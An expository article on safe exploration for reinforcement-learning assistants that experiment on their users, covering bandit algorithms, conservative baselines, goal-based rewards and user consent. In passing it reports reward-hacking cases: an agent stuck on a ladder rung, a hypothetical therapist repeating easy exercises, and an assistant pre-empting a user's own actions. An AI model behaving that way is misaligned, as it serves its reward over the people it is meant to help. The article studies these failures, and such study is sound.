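# Safe exploration in reinforcement-learning assistants that act on a user's behaviour

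## The problem: an assistant that learns by trying things on its user

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program, called the agent, observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical score called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. It has no list of correct answers, so it has to try some actions to find out what they do.

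Some assistants learn by trying things on the people who use them. They send a prompt, make a suggestion or block an app, record what the person does next, and adjust. Safe exploration is the problem of letting a learner try things without causing serious harm. These assistants run every trial on the user, so any harm affects the person they are meant to help.

A user wants to walk 8,000 steps a day and plans to do it by taking a walk at lunch. She installs an assistant on her phone and lets it send prompts and propose alternatives, such as an evening walk when it rains at noon. The 8,000 steps are her user-set goal, an outcome she has said she wants. The lunchtime walk is a user-given action, a way of pursuing the goal that she chose herself. An intervention is anything the assistant does to influence her, such as a prompt, suggestion, reminder or restriction. At the start, the assistant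 has no data on whether she responds better to a reminder at 11:45 or a suggestion at six in the evening, or whether either makes any difference, so it sends them to find out.

Several kinds of existing system fit this description:

- Among health and habit apps, the HeartSteps study adapts the phone notifications with which it encourages people to walk, as Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, describe.
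- Among browser extensions against distraction, Stanford's *HabitLab* takes the user's goals and looks for suitable interventions "via experimentation".
- Among coding assistants, the Tab feature of the code editor Cursor learns from the suggestions that programmers accept and reject, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.
- Among general assistants, a desktop agent named Coco, which Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) present in *Deep Personalization*, watches the screen and learns when to offer help from whether the user engages or dismisses it.
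- Shopping assistants can learn from behaviour too, and *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses completed purchases as the reward.

### Learning by trial

An assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose an intervention, or none, in each situation. A very simple policy might be to send a motivational message if the user is below her step goal at five o'clock. The assistant learns by improving its policy from experience, and most apps of this kind treat the task as a contextual bandit. In each round, the assistant sees a situation, picks one action and observes the reward of only that action. If it sends the 11:45 reminder and the user walks, it does not observe what she would have done without it.

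The bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler in front of a machine with several levers, each with its own unknown odds. Pulling a lever that has paid well so far teaches the gambler nothing about the others. Exploration is choosing an action to learn what it does, when another looks better on current evidence.

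Russo and colleagues simulate a numerical example that shows what happens without exploration. In the walker's case, suppose three prompts would get her walking on 90%, 80% and 70% of occasions. The assistant has no information at first, so it estimates 50% for each. By chance it starts by sending the third prompt twice, and she walks both times. Its estimate for that prompt rises, while the other two stay at 50%. An assistant that always picks the highest estimate (a greedy learner) then keeps sending the third prompt, and its estimate settles near the true 70%. That is still above 50%, so the assistant never tries the prompt that works 90% of the time.

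Regret measures the loss. It is the total reward lost by not having chosen the best action from the start:

regret after T rounds = the sum, over all T rounds, of (reward of the best action − reward of the chosen action)

Over 1,000 prompts, the stuck assistant produces on average 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 200 fewer walks than it could have, and the shortfall keeps growing by one walk for every five prompts.

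The crudest remedy is to act at random in a small share of rounds, but this wastes trials. Russo and colleagues give the case of an agent that has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action only five times, with two successes. Random exploration tries the second action as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. The third might be the best, because although its observed success rate is 40%, five trials leave roughly an 18% chance that its true rate is above 60%.

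Thompson sampling uses this difference. It chooses each action with the probability that that action is the best one, given the data so far. To do this, the agent draws one plausible success rate for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. It draws from a wide range when it has few data on an action and from a narrow range when it has many. In the example, it picks the first action about 82% of the time, the second almost never and the third about 18% of the time. If the third turns out to be poor, further trials narrow its range and the agent stops picking it.

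For a version of Thompson sampling that serves many users with different goals, Mandyam and colleagues proved that expected regret, the total loss from choosing worse actions while learning, is at most of the order of L·d·√N, up to logarithmic factors. N is the number of decisions across all users, d is the number of features that describe a situation, and L is how sharply a user's satisfaction can change with the outcome. If N grows a hundredfold, the bound grows about tenfold, so the bound on average loss per decision falls to about a tenth.

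But the assistant never quite stops exploring. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) cites the statistician Herbert Robbins's 1952 observation that a procedure must try every action infinitely often to maximise long-run average reward, or it risks missing the best one. A gambler with unlimited rounds loses little by this, but for as long as the walker keeps the app, she will occasionally get a prompt that, judging by the assistant's own data, is probably worse than another it could have sent.

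### Safe exploration in 2016 and since

Regret adds up losses across trials, so one large loss can count the same as many small ones. AI safety researchers worried about a single disastrous trial. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed safe exploration among five practical research problems. They asked how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Their running example was a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Similarly, a robot helicopter that explores at random may fly into the ground.

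The usual fix at the time was to program the forbidden cases in by hand, for instance an override that makes the helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. For other settings they collected six lines of research:

- optimise for bad outcomes as well as for the average;
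- learn from demonstrations;
- practise in simulation;
- explore only where any mistake is recoverable;
- allow only those actions from which a trusted policy could recover;
- check risky actions with a human.

Later work made the requirement stricter. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), safe reinforcement learning in general requires the final policy to be safe, while safe exploration also requires every intermediate policy to be safe. Formally, some function h of the state must satisfy h(x_t) ≤ 0 at every time step t. By that standard, an assistant that has become considerate after six months still fails if it made the user miserable in the second month.

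The formula also shows why the theory transfers badly. For a helicopter, h can be a minimum altitude, but nobody can write down the corresponding function for a person's patience, which also differs between people. The simplest methods assume that the agent knows the exact safety constraint in advance, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that this may not hold in practice. The agent could instead learn the constraint from the user, but under the usual methods it has to reach an unsafe state before the user can give feedback on it. Leike and Reddy (2019) note this problem in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, where they include "writing an embarrassing email to one's boss" among the unsafe states an agent should not explore.

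Simulation, the standard protection for robots, is weak here too. OpenAI's *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019) predicted that training would move from simulators to the real world because things like human-AI interaction are hard to simulate. This has happened at Cursor. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they train their coding agent on the responses of live users and release a new version as often as every five hours. Their reason was that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

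### When the environment is a person

William Thompson devised his bandit method in 1933 to allocate treatments in medical trials, and *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) traces the initial motivation for bandit problems to the design of "ethical" trials that would yield useful data while limiting harm to patients. Each round of such a trial involves a new patient, but the walking assistant runs all its trials on one woman, and the effects of each carry over into the next.

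The standard model leaves out the effect of earlier prompts on the user. Russo and colleagues assume in their basic example that success rates are fixed over time, and Mandyam and colleagues treat each situation as an independent draw, so today's prompt has no influence on the circumstances in which tomorrow's arrives. Both assumptions fit a slot machine but not a walker, who remembers the first nine identical reminders when the tenth arrives and tires of them. Mandyam and colleagues summarise field studies in which adaptive notifications could raise physical activity, but people followed them less and less over time. This weakening of an intervention's effect through repetition is called habituation. A learner that assumes fixed success rates would treat the decline as bad luck or the result of a bad prompt, when the cause may be the number of prompts.

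She adapts as well. If a reminder comes every day at 11:45, she may stop planning her walks and wait for it. The assistant then records a strong response to the reminder, but part of that response comes from a dependence the assistant created.

The user may also change her goal, for example by lowering it to 5,000 steps because her knee hurts. Most methods for personalising AI agents still assume that preferences don't change, according to *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026). Mandyam and colleagues let the user revise her goal at any time, and they acknowledge that this breaks the usual bandit assumptions. They therefore learn only how interventions affect measurable outcomes such as steps, and compute the reward from her current stated goal. This works as long as prompts keep affecting steps in the same way, so it handles a user who announces a new target much better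 than one who has quietly stopped reading the notifications.

Finally, the user can abandon the assistant, meaning she stops using it for good. This is the closest equivalent here to the crashed helicopter, because later improvements in the policy cannot help her. The square-root bound on regret does not cover abandonment, because it assumes that all N decisions take place.

A richer model, such as a Markov decision process, could represent some of this, including fatigue and memory, because each action can change the situation in which the agent takes the next one. But Mandyam and colleagues observe that such models typically need too much data to be feasible for health apps, which is why bandit approximations are common there. At five prompts a day, the 1,000 rounds of the example above would take one user 200 days. Cursor's Tab, by comparison, handles over 400 million requests a day. Pooling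 data across users eases the shortage but requires assuming that people respond alike.

Experimenting on a user also raises the question of consent. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) holds adaptive experiments to the same ethical rules as classic randomised ones, including informed consent and a favourable balance of risk and benefit for every option. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, argue that systems which experiment on users autonomously carry their own risks, and that these have received too little attention. A user who allows notifications has agreed to receive prompts, but probably not prompts whose main purpose is to help the assistant learn.

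### Four ways a trial can go wrong

Very little that a walking app does is catastrophic in the 2016 sense. Its trials fail in less dramatic ways, which must be distinguished because they show up differently in the data and need different remedies.

The mildest harm is that a trial annoys the user, as when a prompt arrives during a meeting and the user swipes it away. One such prompt hardly matters, but repeated interventions wear on the user. Researchers call this cumulative effect burden, and a step counter does not measure it.

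A trial can also replace something the user had chosen. At 11:45 the assistant tests a new suggestion, that she walk this evening instead of at lunchtime as she had planned. She agrees, but work overruns and she ends the day on 3,000 steps. The data at least show that loss. If she does take the evening walk and reaches 8,000 steps, the assistant records a success, although she has given up a midday break that she wanted for its own sake. The result of a trial should be compared with the baseline, a known and acceptable course of action, which here is the walk she had planned.

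A trial can also make the user quit. If she deletes the app after too many suggestions, she loses the useful prompts along with the bad ones. The learner then gets no more data from her, and that gap is easy to misread. If the designers average only over the people who remain, a policy that drives users away can look better than it is.

The last failure occurs when a trial strengthens a harmful pattern. Suppose the assistant finds that the most effective message is one sent at ten at night, telling the user she is 2,000 steps short of her goal. She goes out, reaches the goal, sleeps less, and relies on the late walk more each week. Every repetition raises the reward. More data can in principle correct the other errors, but here it makes the assistant more confident in the wrong policy.

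This last case only partly fits Amodei and colleagues' definition of safe exploration. They placed safe exploration among the problems that arise even when the designer has specified the correct objective, and dealt with wrong objectives under other headings, such as negative side effects. In a walking assistant, the two kinds of problem occur together. The assistant first sent the ten o'clock message as an exploratory trial, and kept sending it because the reward counted steps but not sleep.

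## Turning the user's goals into the reward

An app that uses the daily step count as its reward will treat 15,000 steps as better than 8,000 for everyone, including a user who wants to stop at 8,000 and keep the evening free. According to Mandyam and colleagues, earlier adaptive health apps all had this flaw because researchers picked one outcome, such as steps, calories or stress, and the algorithm tried to move it in the same direction for every participant. Their method uses a model shared by all users to predict what an intervention will do, then uses each user's stated goal to determine how good that result is for that user.

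### From steps to reward

The shared model makes a linear prediction. For each outcome, such as steps or hours of sleep:

outcome = φ · θ + noise

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the situation and the intervention: the time of day, yesterday's steps, and how many prompts the user has already had. θ is a list of coefficients, the same for all users, which the algorithm has to learn.

A utility function U then turns an outcome into a score for how well it meets one of the user's goals or preferences. One utility can stand for a step target, another for a dislike of notifications. Each has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

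reward = w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + w_K·U_K

The algorithm knows the utilities and the weights from the start, because the user or the designer has supplied them. Only θ is unknown. At each decision the algorithm then does the following:

1. It draws one plausible θ for each outcome, given the data so far from all users.
2. It uses the draw to predict the outcome of every available intervention, including none.
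3. It passes those predictions through this user's utilities and weights.
4. It chooses the intervention with the highest total.
5. It records the outcome and updates the shared estimates.

This is Thompson sampling, except that it draws an outcome for each action and calculates the reward from that outcome, instead of drawing the reward directly.

For the walker, let the first utility be the share of her 8,000-step goal that she reaches, capped at 1, with a weight of 0.7. The second is burden, a loss of (n/10)² after n prompts, with a weight of 0.3. Suppose the assistant has learned that she walks 7,500 steps on a day without a prompt and 8,500 on a day with one. A prompt then raises the first utility from 0.9375 to 1, which is worth 0.7 × 0.0625 = 0.044. That gain is the same every time, but each prompt adds more burden than the one before.

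| Prompt | Gain towards the goal | Added burden | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.044 | 0.003 | send |
| 4th | 0.044 | 0.021 | send |
| 7th | 0.044 | 0.039 | send |
| 8th | 0.044 | 0.045 | stay silent |

The assistant sends seven prompts and stops. It never resumes, because the count in this example never falls, whereas more realistic models let burden fade with time. An assistant that maximised steps would never stop, since every prompt adds 1,000 steps. By its sixteenth prompt, the walker's reward would be below zero, even though she was reaching her goal every day.

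If her sore knee makes her lower the goal to 5,000, she passes it without help, so prompting her gains nothing and the assistant stops at once. If she raises the goal to 10,000, the same calculation gives twelve prompts. Neither change requires new data, because each changes only the utility.

Knowing the user's goal also spares her some exploration. Suppose her target is 5,000 steps and the assistant is very unsure whether a prompt adds 200 steps or 2,000. As long as its draws put her above 5,000 without a prompt, sending and not sending both earn the full goal score, so the assistant doesn't send one because of the burden it would add. It can learn the size of the effect from users for whom that size changes whether a prompt is worth sending.

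Personal goals add little regret. The square-root bound is the usual one for linear Thompson sampling, multiplied by a constant L, the steepest slope of any utility. An error in the predicted number of steps changes the utility by at most L times that error. The walker's capped share rises by 1/8,000 per step, so an error of 100 steps shifts it by at most 0.0125. An all-or-nothing goal, worth 1 at 8,000 steps and 0 at 7,999, has no such limit, so the proof does not cover it. The proof also assumes that the algorithm updates after every user, while a real app decides for many users at once.

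Low regret means only that the assistant chose well according to this reward. If the utilities misdescribe what the walker wants, the regret bound still holds, but the assistant serves her badly.

### Two tests in simulation

Mandyam and colleagues first built a step-count simulator modelled on HeartSteps. It simulated 20 active users with a goal of 10,000 steps and 20 inactive users with a goal of 5,600, over 100 time steps. Prompts became less effective as they accumulated, and the burden on users grew with the square of the number of prompts. Active users gave more weight to steps, and inactive users to being left alone.

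The researchers compared four learners: their own algorithm, a version of it that learned separately for each user, Thompson sampling on raw steps, and random choice. Their own algorithm had the lowest average regret over 100 runs. The version that learned separately for each user was slower to learn, and the two learners that ignored burden fell further behind over time. That last result was almost certain in advance, because the researchers judged every learner by a reward that included a quadratic penalty for burden. Their comparison of two fixed rules on 20 active users is more informative. Always sending a prompt produced more steps, but sending one only when a user was below her goal earned more reward and still got users to their goals.

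The second test used real behavioural data from a 2021 study that tried 54 interventions on more than 60,000 members of an American gym chain over four weeks. Mandyam and colleagues fitted a model to those records to estimate how often a member would have visited under a different intervention. The gym data contained no preferences, so the researchers surveyed 220 people online and kept 209 after checks on attention and completion time. Respondents rated how much each of five kinds of intervention would motivate them. On average, they rated payments highest and notifications lowest, though individuals differed widely. The researchers then matched each respondent to a gym member of similar age, gender, membership status and attendance.

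The reward in this test was a weighted sum of gym visits and agreement with the person's stated preferences. The preferences got more weight for people who said they would not follow an AI's advice.

All policies, including random choice, led to a similar number of gym visits, but the personalised algorithm's interventions clearly matched people's stated preferences best. This suggests that an assistant can respect preferences with little loss of attendance, mostly because the choice of intervention hardly affected attendance. The test provides no evidence that personal rewards increase gym visits. They might in practice, since people may respond better to interventions they like, but the simulator could not show this because the preferences came from different people and had no influence on the simulated visits.

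Mandyam and colleagues list other gaps. People tend to have goals like "I want to feel healthier in my body", which a utility function cannot use directly. Goals and preferences also change. The algorithm allows for that, but neither simulation tested a change of goal. The survey may not have captured what people really prefer, and a field study was still a long-term aim.

One hope is that language models could help turn vague goals into measurable ones. *Bloom* (2025) describes a phone app that combines a language-model coach with goal setting, activity tracking and notifications. A four-week randomised field study with 54 participants compared the app with a version without the language model. The study tested the coaching, but not whether a goal worked out in conversation makes a good reward for a reinforcement-learning assistant.

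### Goals the user has not fully stated

Another approach is to let the assistant act before the goal is clear, but have it track its uncertainty about the goal. An assistance game models this formally. The user and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the user knows. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the user does.

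If the walker has said only that she wants to feel healthier, she might mean more exercise or more sleep. If she then ignores a late prompt and goes to bed, sleep becomes the likelier meaning. While both remain plausible, an assistant that does well in the game has a reason to choose interventions that suit both, or to ask her which she means.

Researchers had long considered such games too hard to solve outside toy problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled one with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant helps a person build a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, but it can't see the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point and doing so incorrectly loses one, whichever player does it.

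A standard reinforcement-learning method failed here because most of the assistant's early blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from acting and acting in their place. A walking assistant credited only for walks it prompted would have the same incentive to pre-empt walks its user had already planned.

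The algorithm that worked, also named AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and pick the assistant's action.

In tests with a simulated builder, AssistanceZero cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. Two assistants trained by imitation, one similar to code autocompletion and one fine-tuned on a human expert's moves, each saved the builder only four or five actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert, and needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built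 a wall one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues also see a safety benefit in assistance games. An assistant that learns from approval can gain by misleading the user, while in an assistance game its score depends on the user's actual goal. But the assistant never observes that goal directly in use, so it relies on a model of how people act when they want something. The researchers trained theirs on 18 recorded building sessions by five people, combined with planning, and it predicted builders' actions fairly well. Builders could see the plan as a transparent overlay, the plan stayed fixed, and anyone could undo a misplaced block in one move. A person who wants to feel healthier has no such plan. If she skips a walk, she may value rest, be tired, or have forgotten, and an assistant with a poor model of her will draw the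 wrong conclusion.

### When the assistant mistakes a means for an end

An assistant that learns goals from behaviour may also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream. The assistant cannot tell which from her choice alone. If she eats them for her health, then in the paper's terms health is a terminal goal, something she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, something she does to get it.

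Common methods of learning a reward from choices assume that people pick the option that is better in itself, but people also consider what an option will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, the standard method learns the anticipated future reward of each situation and treats it as the reward of being there. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not correct the error.

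Rewarding an assistant for progress as well as success can lead it to keep making progress without ever succeeding. The central example has three states: waiting, preparing and succeeding. Suppose waiting lasts 100 rounds on average and earns nothing, preparing loses 1 point a round, and success earns 100 points and sends the agent back to waiting. An agent that always moves on earns 99 points every 102 rounds, or 0.97 per round. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives 5 points a round for preparing. Under that reward, moving on earns (5 + 100) / 102, or about 1.03 per round, while continuing to prepare earns 5. The agent therefore prepares forever, and its true result is −1 per round, the worst possible.

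Marklund and colleagues show that even a slight mixture of means and ends is enough for this when success brings a large reward and is hard to repeat. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards will not fit their exact definition of the error. But something similar has happened in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a longer preprint of the same work, describes an agent from a 2018 study that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from people. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key to finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung because it received learned reward for being there.

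Another example in the preprint is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually increases the time. If the learned reward counts each short success, and patients leave once cured, the therapist maximises its reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

The risk is greater for goals that a person reaches once, such as quitting smoking or finishing a dissertation, than for a daily step goal, which the walker can reach again tomorrow. An assistant rewarded for planning sessions could keep a student planning instead of writing. Asking users for their goal avoids the error of inferring it from their choices, but designers can reintroduce that error by giving bonus points for opening the app or keeping up a streak. The preprint cites a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and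 Russell for adding bonuses for progress without changing which policies are best.

### Goals that weaken with use

People may state a goal clearly and still abandon it when tempted. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) studied this in *Not Now, Ask Later* using HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on websites they choose. Its interventions range from easy, such as a timer at the top of the page, to hard, such as a countdown that closes the tab. The harder ones saved more time. The median Facebook visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention and 135 seconds with a hard one.

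When they installed HabitLab, most of the 8,372 users who answered wanted some kind of intervention. On later visits, the extension repeatedly prompted users to choose how difficult that visit's intervention should be. The 1,240 people who kept it installed and answered at least 200 times chose easier interventions over time, and by the 200th answer 73% chose none.

In a second experiment, 644 users could also choose whether to be asked again on the next visit or in an hour, a day or a week. The most common combination was no intervention now and the same question on the next visit. But once users had settled into refusing interventions, they rarely went back to harder options.

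Kovacs and colleagues think that users give in to temptation but want to keep seeing themselves as about to resume. They also consider less flattering explanations for the drift. Some users may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline that had since passed, or found that the interventions no longer worked. Others may like being asked, although the question itself did not shorten their visits.

An assistant has to decide which of these signals to follow. The algorithm of Mandyam and colleagues accepts the user's current stated goal without question. If it treated every refusal as a new preference, the weight on burden would rise until the assistant earned the most reward by staying silent. Holding users to the choice they made at installation is no better, because it overrides people whose priorities really have changed, and a mismatch in difficulty is a common reason for uninstalling HabitLab.

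Kovacs and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how strict the assistant should be in the future, or defaulting to a somewhat stricter level than they would pick on the spot. The first suggestion is safer because the decision stays with the user. If she says "not now", the assistant can accept that for this visit without changing her goal, then ask about the goal at a quiet time. If she then says that she no longer wants to cut down, it should believe her. If she asks to be asked again, the assistant has permission to ask, but not to block the page.

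The assistant does not need to ask often. A user's last answer predicted her current one 96.1% of the time when HabitLab asked at most hourly, and 92.8% when it asked at most weekly. Frequent questions also drove people away. In an experiment with 1,108 users over 528 days, those who got the question on a quarter of visits were 22% less likely to leave at any given time than those who got it on every visit. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that an occasional question helps by giving people a sense of control. Their data support asking less, but do not show that asking occasionally is better than never asking, because the analysis compared each group only with the one that got the question on every visit.

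### Who sets the goal

An assistant could go further and propose the goals. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a prototype that does this, described in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*. Users listed their goals and milestones, estimated the hours each would take, and rated each goal's value relative to the most important thing they wanted to get done in their lives. The program ranked milestones by value per hour and suggested the goal at the top.

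An online experiment with 259 participants compared the program's suggestions with goals picked at random from the user's own list and with goals that people chose unaided. Participants rated the suggestions as less useful and less interesting than both alternatives. They planned to spend a median of two hours on a suggested goal in the coming week, compared with eight on a goal they chose unaided, though part of that gap may be due to the suggested goals being smaller.

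Two things seem to have gone wrong. First, the program ranked goals by points per hour, which favoured quick tasks over the important ones its designers had wanted to favour. A life goal worth 100 points that takes 1,000 hours scores 0.1 points per hour, while an errand worth 5 points that takes two hours scores 2.5. Second, people had not chosen the program's goals themselves. Median motivation was 8 out of 10 for self-chosen goals, 6.3 for the program's and 6 for random ones, and the last two did not differ significantly. A better ranking might fix the first problem but would probably leave much of the second. Lieder and colleagues propose letting users pick from several suggestions. Their measures were all self-reports, so some suggestions may have been better than people thought. But a preference for one's own choices does not explain why people rated the random goals as more useful than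 the program's.

Designers can also change a goal without proposing a new one, by changing the weights in the reward. In one version of the gym simulation, Mandyam and colleagues steadily reduced the weight on people's preferences to zero over the four weeks, so that attendance counted for more and more. The schedule was meant to build trust early on, but the researchers chose it, not the participants. The weights matter in the walker's example too. With weights of 0.7 for steps and 0.3 for burden, the assistant sends seven prompts before it stops. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it sends 28, though her stated goal is still 8,000 steps. Few users could say whether they want a burden weight of 0.1 or 0.3, but most could choose between seven prompts and 28, so an assistant can ask them that instead.

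## The user's own actions as the default, and how far to depart from them

The walker has chosen a goal and a way of reaching it. Suppose her lunchtime walk gets her to 8,000 steps on 60% of days. It fits into her day, she has agreed to it, and both she and the assistant know roughly what it achieves. An evening walk might succeed on 80% of days or on 20%, and the only way to find out is to try it. If the assistant always sticks to her plan, she may be left with a mediocre routine for years, but if it departs from the plan freely, she bears the consequences of its bad guesses.

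### A budget for trials

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this trade-off for companies. In their example, the manager of a fictional website wants to test new page designs but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below current revenue at any time. The existing design is the baseline, and a constant α sets the shortfall the manager will tolerate. After every round t, the learner must satisfy:

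total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per round. Because the condition applies at every t, the learner cannot lose heavily in the first month and make up for it by the end of the year.

If the walker earns one point for each day she reaches her goal, μ₀ is 0.6, and with α set to 0.1 the floor is 0.54 points a day. Each lunchtime walk earns 0.6 points on average, which leaves a surplus of 0.06 that can be saved for trials of other actions. An untried action might earn nothing, so the assistant needs the surplus from nine lunchtime walks to cover a shortfall of 0.54. If the assistant knows that the evening walk succeeds on at least 30% of days, the expected shortfall is at most 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24. Four lunchtime walks cover that, so the assistant can try the evening walk one day in five.

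| Evening walk's guaranteed success rate | Most a trial can cost | Lunchtime walks that pay for it | Days open to trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.54 | 9 | 1 in 10 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 48% | 0.06 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 54% | 0 | 0 | all |

The assistant must build up a margin of reward above the floor before it explores, so it leaves a new user undisturbed for nine days before first trying something unknown. She can still have an unlucky fortnight, because the floor applies only to expected reward and her own plan already fails on four days in ten.

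### How the assistant works out what it can afford

The guaranteed success rate comes from a confidence bound. In each round, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, called Conservative UCB, does the following:

1. For each action, it calculates a range that very probably contains the true success rate.
2. It picks the action whose range has the highest upper end. This optimistic rule is a common alternative to Thompson sampling.
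3. It adds up the reward so far, counting every past trial at the lower end of its range, and checks whether the total would stay above the floor if the new action were also worth only its lower end.
4. If the total stays above the floor, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the baseline.

The lower end of the range for an untried action is zero. As results come in, the range narrows and its lower end rises. The algorithm then revalues all past trials of that action at the new lower end, which restores part of the budget.

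Suppose the evening walk succeeds on 80% of days, and the trials match that rate exactly. The assistant uses the simplest range that Wu and colleagues propose, with its width halved because the outcomes are yes or no, and allows a 5% chance of error. Each of the first seven trials then requires nine lunchtime walks. Ten trials take about three months, after which the guaranteed rate is still only about 10%. Revaluation then makes trials more frequent, and after about five months, with some 40 trials and 110 lunchtime walks completed, the assistant can switch to evening walks for good. Compared with switching on the first day, the walker has missed her goal on about 110 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 22 extra days. If the evening walk had been useless, the same rule would have limited her expected loss to a tenth of what lunchtime walks would have brought.

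Wu and colleagues proved that regret is at most of the order of √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where n is the number of rounds, K the number of alternatives and L a slowly growing logarithmic term. The first term is the regret from ordinary learning, and the second is the regret added by the constraint. Halving α doubles the second term. A cruder method, which saves up a budget first and then explores without restriction, can multiply the whole regret by 1/(αμ₀), or about 17 in the walker's case. In the worst case, every algorithm that respects the floor incurs regret of order K/(αμ₀), so some added regret is unavoidable. This regret grows with the number of alternatives, which is a reason to test two or three promising suggestions instead of twenty.

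The five-month estimate assumes that success rates stay fixed, so that a lunchtime walk is worth as much after a trial as before it. A week of evening walks might break the lunchtime habit, and the budget would then be based on a fallback that no longer works. Wu and colleagues also give a version in which the alternatives' rewards can change arbitrarily, but it still assumes a fixed reward for the baseline. The added regret in that version has (αμ₀)² in the denominator, which raises the factor of 17 to about 280.

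### Floors for different situations

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) let the baseline's reward vary with the situation, as when a lunchtime walk works better in sunshine than in rain. Their algorithm predicts rewards with a linear formula and keeps track of all the coefficients that fit the data. It departs from the baseline only if the total reward so far would stay above the floor even under the worst of those coefficients. They proved that the reward lost to caution stops growing after a while, whereas the earlier bound on this loss keeps rising slowly with time.

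That constant can be very large, though. The bound on the number of baseline rounds includes a factor of 114·d², where d is the number of features that describe a situation and an action. With five features the factor is 2,850, which is then divided by a term that shrinks as α shrinks. Proofs of this kind usually overstate the number of rounds needed, but the guarantee is still of little use to one person making one decision a day. An assistant would have to draw on other users' data or on methods that learn from fewer decisions.

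Another weakness of a running total is that good results on easy days can allow a trial on a bad one. After nine sunny lunchtimes that went well, the assistant could experiment on the day the walker's knee hurts. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) therefore applies a safety limit in each situation separately, on the grounds that slack in one situation does not make a decision in another safe. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) similarly requires the action in every round to earn at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward.

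If every single action must clear the floor, the assistant can never try something that might achieve nothing. The 2025 method instead applies the floor to the average over the assistant's own random choice, so the assistant can sometimes try an unknown action. Applied to the walker's reward, this method would allow a 10% chance of a trial each day, since 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. That gives about as many trials as the running total allows, but the assistant cannot save them up and use them all in one week.

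A percentage floor also lets losses accumulate for as long as she uses the app. Over 1,000 days, an α of 0.1 permits 60 fewer successful days than the lunchtime walk would have brought. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) sets a limit on total expected loss that grows logarithmically, so the limit rises as much between day 100 and day 1,000 as between day 10 and day 100. The paper also warns that existing guarantees assume different constraints and kinds of feedback, so designers need to check those assumptions before adding a conservative rule to a learner. For instance, *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) suggests health care as a use but assumes a baseline with a known, constant reward, which few daily routines have.

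In this literature a manager chooses α and the company bears the loss. Here the walker bears the loss, so the assistant should ask her whether she would give up one day in ten to try something new.

### When the user is still finding out what works

So far the baseline has been a settled routine, but the walker may have chosen lunchtime after trying only one evening, which was wet. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a person who is still learning what they like. In each round the person picks an action based on their results so far. The assistant sees that choice and carries out either the same action or a different one. Only the person observes the result.

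If the person already knows which action is best and only occasionally makes a mistake, the assistant can help simply by carrying out their most frequent choice. The total expected regret then stays finite, however long the interaction continues.

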